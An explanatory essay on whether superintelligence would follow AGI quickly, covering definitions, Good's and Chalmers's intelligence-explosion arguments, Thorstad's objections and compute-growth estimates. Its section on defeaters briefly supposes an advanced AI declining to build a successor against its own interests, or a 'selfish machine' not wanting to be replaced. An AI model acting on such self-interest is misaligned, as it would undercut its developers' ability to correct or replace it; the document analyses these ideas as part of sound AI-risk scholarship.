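# From AGI to superintelligence: why the step is argued to be hard to avoid, and how planners reason back from it

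## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what exactly is claimed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is an AI system far beyond humans at virtually all of them. A chess program is neither, because it beats every human at one thing and can do nothing else. Several of the largest AI companies have said they want to build AGI, and some also aim for superintelligence.

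Many people who work on AI risk think superintelligence would come soon after AGI. Once a machine can do what a person can, they reason, its makers can run more copies of it, give it more computing power, find better methods or have it design its successor, and at least one of these will take it well past human level. Some of them conclude that anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence has to restrict AI before AGI exists, because afterwards there may be too little time to act. This argument contains several separate claims, and the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" are loose enough that people can agree with it while expecting quite different things.

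### How far apart the two levels are

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *From AGI to ASI*, an unusually careful attempt to define these terms, in June 2026 and has since revised it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a modest bar, since the median human cannot design a computer chip or run a machine-learning experiment. They add that the first AGI will in practice be superhuman at many things, because current models already are.

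By their standard, an ASI would reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field, on virtually any task. Each group would spend ten years working together on a single problem, and the ASI would need perhaps a tenth of that time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with good enough tools they could first build an ASI and then hand it the problem. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years would do 300,000 years of expert work, and the ASI would have to beat their result in about one year.

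Other writers set different thresholds for both terms. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) reserves AGI for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. That is a much stricter standard than median human ability. Genewein and colleagues would say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks is already arguably a form of superintelligence, between their definitions of AGI and ASI, so what Aguirre calls AGI is partway to what they call ASI.

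A looser definition of superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Taken literally, "all" is more demanding than "virtually all", but this definition compares the AI with humans and doesn't require it to outperform a research field of thirty thousand people.

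The choice of definitions matters a great deal for the word "quickly". Take an invented timeline:

- in year 0, a system matches the median human on most tasks
- in year 2, it matches the best humans
- in year 3, it is substantially better than any human at everything
- in year 7, it outperforms whole research fields.

Someone who uses Aguirre's definition of AGI and the looser definition of ASI will report that superintelligence followed AGI within a year. Someone who uses DeepMind's definitions for both will report a gap of seven years in the same history. Both are right, because they agree on what happened and differ only in their definitions. A strict definition of AGI makes a fast step to superintelligence easier to believe, since much of the progress has already been made by the time AGI arrives, while a strict definition of ASI makes it harder to believe.

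Much of the argument that superintelligence would follow AGI quickly depends on AI that can do AI research, which is specialist work. A system could meet DeepMind's threshold for AGI and still be a poor researcher. Rapid progress might also begin before anyone agrees that AGI exists, if a system excels at research but still fails at things most adults can do.

### Why AGI may have no clear date

That last possibility is plausible because AI systems do not improve evenly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this in 2024. According to The Indian Express article *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Karpathy contrasted it with the human brain, in which many abilities are closely correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. An AI system's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another.

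On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, it was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI assistance after September.

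In the same month, researchers released ShellBench, which tests agents on everyday personal tasks using a simulated jumble of emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. UA.News reported in *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* that the most advanced agents failed more than a third of their attempts. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was given each task three times and succeeded all three times on less than half of the tasks. In 79.5% of cases, the agents did not account for the need to pick up a child from school.

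Part of the explanation is how developers train these systems. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds, works best where a computer can check the answer automatically, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has looked at both kinds of task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These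 weaknesses matter for the question of speed because picking a promising research direction also takes judgment.

After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

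Definitions of AGI vary enough to support almost any answer about when it arrives. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates it to the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however badly. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this view treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot was general but weak. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is much stricter. It proposes testing AI systems with the batteries that psychologists use on people, and counts a system as AGI only if it scores 100%, the level of a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, gives scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with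 long-term memory among the worst gaps. Both models are old by now, but the test still requires every ability to reach the adult level, so the date of AGI depends on the weakest one.

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, took a similar view in February 2026. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes his forecast that AGI would take five to eight more years, because it requires an end to the jaggedness, including systems that keep learning after release. At the same summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued instead that if capabilities stay jagged there may never be an "AGI moment", and that a system could have dangerous abilities while it remains stupid in other ways. Das, in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, reports that Bengio called the idea of AI reaching the human level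 "meaningless" now.

Bengio's point seems right about dates. AGI is likely to arrive over a period of years, from when the first important ability passes the human level to when the last one does. But this does not settle how fast superintelligence would follow. On a strict definition of AGI, most abilities will be far past human level by the time the last one reaches it, which shortens the remaining distance to superintelligence. Yet superintelligence also requires strength at virtually everything, so a persistent weakness in, say, long-term planning would delay both.

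### Four claims that people run together

With the terms in hand, the argument comes apart into four claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible after AGI.
2. It would come fast.
3. People would find it hard not to build it.
4. Therefore restrictions on AI must bind before AGI.

A person can accept each of these and reject the next.

The claim that superintelligence is **possible** is the easiest to accept. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and there is no obvious reason why machines should share the human brain's limits. Genewein and colleagues give more specific reasons. An AI is a program, so its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can run it faster on better hardware. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs working together.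 Someone could accept all of this and still not expect superintelligence until 2090.

The real disagreement starts with speed, and much of it concerns effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Halving the calculations needed for a result therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, then round the product, 11.25, down to 10.

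Tenfold yearly growth in effective compute could lead to very different rates of progress in capability. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, capability rises by one step a year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. Genewein and colleagues do not think anyone can say today which is closer to the truth, and they leave open whether the transformation would take months or decades. They claim only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out". Scher and colleagues make the much stronger claim that substantially superhuman AI may follow within months or a few years if AIs take over AI research. People sometimes cite the more cautious claim in support of the stronger one.

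**Difficulty of declining** is a claim about people and institutions. It does not follow from speed, because fast progress may still be possible to stop. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a very fast takeoff, joined four others in July 2026 to propose a deliberate slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Aguirre likewise expects runaway growth in capability once AIs match human AI researchers, but still calls superintelligence "far from inevitable".

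Those who doubt that people will hold back point to competition. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if they all stopped, but each has reason to carry on as long as the others do.

The practical conclusion is to restrict AI development before AGI. This follows only if preventing superintelligence is hard but feasible, and harder after AGI than before it. If nothing could prevent superintelligence, restrictions would be pointless at any date. Scher and colleagues accordingly want to halt the advance of AI before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research. They do not think governments need to be certain that the danger is real before acting, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

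Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also assumes very rapid progress, but it recommends preparing in advance for the problems this would bring, for example by creating new institutions to prevent an extreme concentration of power. The case for early limits can also be made without the claim about speed. Aguirre thinks AGI would itself be dangerous, through mass automation and the power it would give a handful of companies, and someone who agrees could favour such limits even if superintelligence came fifty years after AGI.

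People who argue for early limits often find them by backchaining, which means starting from an outcome and working back, condition by condition, to what must happen now. If your flight leaves at nine in the morning, you need to be at the gate by half past eight, at the airport by half past seven and out of the house by half past six, so you should pack tonight. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends the habit to people in AI safety, whose daily tasks can seem remote from their goal of preventing a catastrophe. The essay works back from the aim that humanity should not wipe itself out with ASI to whether a particular piece of research is worth doing this week. Planners who start from "nobody builds superintelligence" use the same method to decide which chips, training runs and research to restrict today.

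## The argument that a machine as capable as its makers could build a better one

A machine that was better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at designing AI systems, so it could presumably build better machines than people ever could. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument as early as 1959, and it is still the main philosophical reason to think that AGI could lead to superintelligence.

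### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was capable enough to work on designing a better one. He thought the result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a human baby would then mostly be a matter of spending many times as much money, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby. People could educate this machine, teach it how they had built it and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

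The famous version of this argument is in Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

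Good's claim leaves unclear what the new machine would be better than. If he means better than the machines people design, the claim follows almost directly from his definition. If he means better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, the argument needs another step, since even the best teacher may never have a pupil who surpasses them. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies that step for the first generation in *The Singularity* (2010). People would have designed the first such machine, so if it can design machines beyond the best that people can design, it can design one beyond itself. This still doesn't establish how much better the second machine would be, or whether the process would continue for long.

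Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, and many quotations, including the one in Chalmers's paper, stop there. The full sentence, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So Good, who named the intelligence explosion, saw the danger but still wanted to go ahead, and his paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

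### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which should be about as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI in this sense is close to what the Google DeepMind researchers call AGI, while AI+ is closer to Aguirre's stricter use of the word. The argument has three premises:

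1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning roughly "unless something stops it". In the argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so AGI in 2150 and superintelligence in 2200 would fit.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain seems to be a physical machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle reply that a simulated brain might not really think or understand. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence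 purely by behaviour, because a machine that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it has a mind.

The second premise depends on the method people use to build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same problem, because making an already accurate simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers wrote before anyone knew which method would succeed, and the leading systems of 2026 come from machine learning, so the premise looks stronger now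 than it did then.

### Is there anything special about the human level?

Someone who rejects the second premise could say that humans are already near the limit of possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop exactly at our own level. Chalmers finds both unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the limit.

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives more concrete reasons. It argues that the birth canal helped keep evolution from giving humans larger brains, because it cannot widen much further without making it harder to walk upright. Good had similarly suggested in 1962 that the human head may be about as large as it can be before its owner becomes top-heavy. MIRI points out that AI developers face no such limit and can sometimes raise an AI's computing power tenfold by wiring up more chips.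 Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and computers can have far larger working memories than humans.

Energy is a less straightforward case because, as MIRI concedes, computer hardware is currently far less energy-efficient than the brain. But a brain is limited to the energy one body can supply, while a data centre can draw on a power station. Poor efficiency therefore makes machine intelligence expensive but does not set an upper limit on it.

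MIRI's best example of a machine passing straight through the human level is the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing a match to the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, went from no knowledge of the game to far beyond any human in three days, without studying any human games. This shows that human performance is not a barrier in itself. Go is weaker evidence about abilities such as long-term planning or judgment, because it has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times.

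Good recognised that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can grow too large. He still thought that machine intelligence probably had no ceiling.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh asks why an explosion should start at the human level if that level is arbitrary. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this among his main objections. I think the best answer is that the human level matters only because humans currently do the designing, so the relevant threshold is the point at which machines become good enough at design to take over. Chalmers accepts that a system well below human level could in principle start the process if it were good enough at improving itself.

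### What happens if the gains shrink

Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise, from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers argues for it by induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers and uses that advantage to create a system that is better again by at least the same factor. This system does the same, and after enough generations the result is superintelligence.

The argument works only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the **proportionality thesis** and thinks it is probably the best place to attack the argument. If it is false, a 10% gain might produce only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. None of the 26 commentaries on his paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* concentrated on the thesis, and Chalmers said in a reply that he was mildly disappointed.

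Whether repeated improvement leads to superintelligence depends on how large the gains remain from one generation to the next. If the human designers score 1 and each machine scores 10% higher than its maker, the score after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ. It passes 100, which Chalmers uses as an example of a threshold for superintelligence, at the 49th generation. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before, the score is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on. The machines then keep improving forever but never score above about 1.21.

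There is a lot of room between these two cases:

| Each gain, compared with the one before | Score after 10 generations | Score after 50 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same (always 10%) | 2.6 | 117 | none |
| 98% as large | 2.4 | 22 | about 130 |
| 95% as large | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| half as large | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

So the thesis does not have to be exactly true. If gains shrink by 2% each generation, the score still passes 100, although it takes about 144 generations, but if they shrink by 5%, it never reaches 100. After ten generations the two series look much alike and not very different from steady growth, so a good early record would tell us little about where the process ends.

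The argument assumes a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth becomes a straight line if you measure intelligence logarithmically. Chalmers concedes that the argument will fail on some scales and asks for one that fits our intuitions about intelligence. I don't think this damages the argument much. A different scale can make the growth look less steep, but it doesn't change which machines get built or what they can do, including whether the fiftieth can outperform a whole research field.

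A harder objection is that intelligence may not be a single measurable thing. Chalmers has a version of the argument that doesn't need it to be, which *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes as a clever way around the problem of definition. Chalmers's version relies on two abilities. The first must be self-amplifying, so that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. Programming is an obvious candidate. The second is an ability people care about, such as doing science, and it must increase when the first increases far enough.

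This version suits today's uneven AI systems better than the original. If programming ability explodes, scientific ability might follow closely, but wisdom might not follow at all. Chalmers suggests that the link could be indirect, because a superb programmer with poor judgment might still be able to build a system with good judgment. That may be possible, but the system's makers would need a way to tell good judgment from bad.

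### What could stop it

Chalmers defines a **defeater** as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The definition is narrow because, if it covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would only be that "there will be superintelligence unless there isn't". Diminishing returns, for example, do not count, because they would mean that the systems never had the ability.

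Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of resources, but expects energy to last for many generations of AI+.

Other obstacles are motivational. People may not want to build AI+, or governments may prevent it by legal, financial or military means. An AI+ might also decline to create a more intelligent successor, either because it concluded that doing so was against its own interests or because its designers had made it unwilling. In 1962, Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger.

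Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely of all the obstacles, though far from certain. A successful ban on superintelligence would be a motivational defeater, so the argument already allows for one. Whether people would hold back is a separate question. When Chalmers raised it with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not prevent AI+, for fear that another country would build it first.

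### Thorstad's objections

The most thorough philosophical attack on the argument is David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. Thorstad's five objections are to the claim that AI will go on improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

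Very fast growth over many orders of magnitude is rare, so Thorstad thinks that those who predict it need strong evidence, beyond showing that it is possible. Growth that looks unstoppable often stops, as the history of world population shows. The population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that, in a famous model from 1960, it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

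**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. AI systems doing research would face the same problem. The usual reply is that progress slows only if the problems get harder faster than research effort grows, and automation could make research effort grow very fast. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) uses an economic model to work out when that growth would be enough to offset the diminishing returns.

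A single slow step can limit how much a whole process speeds up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Thorstad expects that some steps, such as mining materials or building factories, can't be sped up much. This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence would grow without limit within months. It is a much weaker objection to a modest version of the claim, since AI research that ran ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

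Physics sets limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips already overheat if engineers push too much power through them. Chalmers agrees there are limits but doubts the human brain is anywhere near them. Thorstad is more concerned that growth slows well before it hits a limit, while engineers look for a way around it.

**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That is about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding and other tasks.

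I find this last objection less convincing than it looks, at least for the games. Elo ratings measure players' strength in chess and Go on a logarithmic scale, where every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Walsh's point about scales applies here too, but it counts against the sceptic. Thorstad could fairly reply that nobody has shown that winning odds are the right measure of intelligence either.

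Thorstad makes a stronger case against Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis, which rests largely on one example. Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was small, but that it was the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Early gains are a poor guide to later ones, as the table shows. It is also unclear whether the gap was small, or whether it was a gap in intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

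The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad objects that Bostrom supports the model by saying that computers doubled in capacity under roughly constant research effort, when the effort to improve chips had grown enormously.

### How much the replies rescue

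In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer Thorstad in two ways. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong growth assumptions, using data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur.

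The first reply seems to me the more important one. Thorstad allows that research with diminishing returns may still get "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and a jump may be enough to cause serious trouble. An AI system only slightly better than the best human researchers, running in many copies, would be much closer to us than we are to mice, but it could still be very hard to control. The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improving AI could plausibly change enough in a short time to matter for safety.

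The second reply is more contested. The model assumes by default that the number of AI "researchers" rises in proportion to effective compute. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that two copies of an AI, unlike two people, do not bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini responded by imagining a laboratory that could duplicate Ava, one of its best researchers. The copies would start out with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring ordinary engineers must settle for less and less talented people. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots. Both have a point, and experiments could help to answer the question.

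### Why the argument gives no date and no speed

If Chalmers's premises are true and nothing intervenes, there will eventually be superintelligence. People have often attached dates to this conclusion, but the dates do not follow from the argument. Good's date of 1978 was a guess. Chalmers lists several later forecasts, including Good's revised date of 2000 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's date of 2021, which Yudkowsky later disowned. All of these dates passed without superintelligence, but that does not weaken the argument.

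The argument also needs an extra premise to show that machines would get faster. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which machines become faster without necessarily becoming more intelligent. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, computing speed doubles after every two subjective years of work, meaning two years as experienced by whoever does the work. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take four years in total, by which time the speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Speed and intelligence could each increase without the other.

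The speed of this process depends on how long each generation takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as the key quantity, and argues that accelerating growth would probably end once the generations could not get any shorter. The 49 generations needed at a steady 10% would take 49 years at one a year, about four years at one a month, and seven weeks at one a day. Neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's gives a reason to expect one of these rates over the others. The rate depends on how long it takes to get more chips, train a new model and test whether it is better.

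## Routes that need no self-improvement: more computing power, more copies, new methods

Superintelligence could follow AGI even if humans did all the AI research. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and only recursive improvement requires AI systems to help build their successors. The other three are more computing power, new methods, and large groups of AGIs working together. Someone convinced by Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion therefore still has to ask whether any of these three would be enough. Developers can pursue all the routes at the same time, and progress on one often helps the others.

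### Why digital minds gain so much from faster computers

People benefit from faster computers too, but an AI benefits more, because the computer is what it thinks with. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that grow with computing power:

- An AI can take in and produce information very quickly. Today's language models read several books in seconds.
- With more chips it can think faster, or follow many lines of thought at once.
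- Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can memorise large parts of the internet.
- Besides copying it exactly, its owners can pause, back up or restart each copy.
- Copies can share experience. If they have the same design, they can even pool the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings.
- It does not depend on one particular machine, so its owners can move it to a better one.

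Copying probably makes the biggest difference. Each human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. The first AI engineer may be very expensive to train, but each copy needs only the chips to run on.

Some of these advantages are still partly hypothetical. Developers mostly fix a model's internal settings before releasing it, so a copy that spends a month on a job does not learn from it as a person would. An AI also can't always learn to make good decisions by studying a record of what another AI did. The brain's slowness may even have helped people. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that humans had to develop deep, compact ideas because they can exchange so little information, and that machines may never face the same pressure.

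### Bigger models, more data and longer thinking

The most familiar route is to keep training larger models on more data with more chips and to let them think for longer before they answer. This approach has worked for most of the past decade. Performance has often followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction errors by about the same percentage. If the cut were 11%, ten such increases would remove about 69% of the errors. This relationship has been fairly reliable over the range researchers have tested, but it concerns prediction errors, and researchers can't use it to tell which new abilities will appear.

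Past increases in effective compute have made models much more capable. Forethought estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about law and science.

There is also a theoretical argument for scaling, based on computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". If thinking is mostly a search through possible explanations and plans, more computing power allows more search and therefore more intelligence. But blind search fails on almost everything except toy problems. Even chess has far too many possible games for a computer to examine them all, so strong chess programs rely on good judgment about which moves to consider. More chips help much more once a system has such judgment,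 but chips alone may not supply it.

Genewein and colleagues see the main uncertainty on this route as how ability grows with scale. It might grow smoothly or in jumps, and each further gain might require much greater resources than the last.

### Could effective compute grow ten billion times in a decade?

Effective compute is estimated to grow about tenfold a year through better chips, higher spending and better algorithms. If that rate held for ten years, effective compute would increase ten billion times. That would be enough to run ten billion copies of an AI, more than there are people on Earth, for every copy that can run today.

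Readers can check the first two factors against estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. In the table's right-hand column, "higher spending" is the growth in chips sold divided by the improvement in chips.

| Yearly growth | Genewein and colleagues | From Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 1.49 times |
| Higher spending | 2.5 times | about 1.7 times |
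| The two combined | 3.75 times | about 2.5 times |
| The two combined, with algorithms improving 3 times | 11.25 times | about 7.5 times |
| Total after ten years | about 32 billion times | about 560 million times |

The figure for chips is very well supported. Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar buys rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%.

The figure for spending does not match recent data. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. That growth includes both better chips and higher spending, so spending alone must have grown much more slowly. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's study of chip prices add up to about $120 billion of spending on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, after inflation, which is growth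 of about 1.6 times.

Continued growth in spending is also the assumption least likely to hold. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. If it grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach about $98 trillion after five years, most of what the world economy produces now. Even at 1.7 times a year, it would pass that level within nine years. Neither rate is likely to last that long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five of the largest technology companies were already on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on investment than their operations bring in.

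Leading AI companies can take a larger share of the world's chips, so their computing power can grow faster than the total supply, at most until that share reaches 100%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The tenfold estimate may still be about right even though one of its parts is too high, because algorithms may be improving faster than it assumes. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate from one study that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would make 15 when multiplied by Epoch AI's figure of 2.5 for chips.

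Their more cautious calculation leaves out the growth in spending. Better chips and better algorithms alone would cut the cost of AI work by a factor of 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, each year, which they round down to four. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and $950 in ten. Actual prices have fallen faster. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, though price cuts can also reflect competition between companies.

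This cautious case is much easier to believe, and it would still transform the economy. But it covers only work that today's AI can already do. A better model may need far more computing power for each task, in which case the number of copies would grow more slowly than the calculation suggests.

The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, depends on memory as well as computing power. An agent has to keep its instructions, notes and earlier steps in memory, and chips must move that information quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power.

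*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Epoch AI modelled agents that each keep about 262,000 tokens, or pieces of text, in memory. For such agents, Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of the older H200, but the next chip, Vera Rubin, should have only 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. Epoch AI therefore expects growth to slow. When it tested the GB300 with a real model, it got about half the capacity it had calculated.

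The number of agents the world's chips can support has recently grown faster than the general estimate implies. Demand has grown faster still, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, so a company that built an AGI could run huge numbers of copies only by taking chips away from paying customers.

### New methods

Developers train a very large neural network to predict text, then refine it with further training, including reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this approach will not reach even human-level AGI without additions, such as a way for models to keep learning after release. They expect many of those additions to develop from present methods. They use "paradigm shift" to mean a more drastic change, such as a completely new kind of network or chips that work more like neurons.

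A better method could take AI past the human level by getting more out of existing chips. Forethought notes that, on some measures, language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. If a single discovery closed that gap, effective compute for training would rise 100,000-fold almost at once, as much as in five years of tenfold annual growth.

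Nobody has shown that such a discovery is possible on ordinary chips, and past progress has mostly come from many small improvements. Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. This route gives little support to the claim that superintelligence would come *quickly* after AGI, since the necessary idea might take two years or forty to find.

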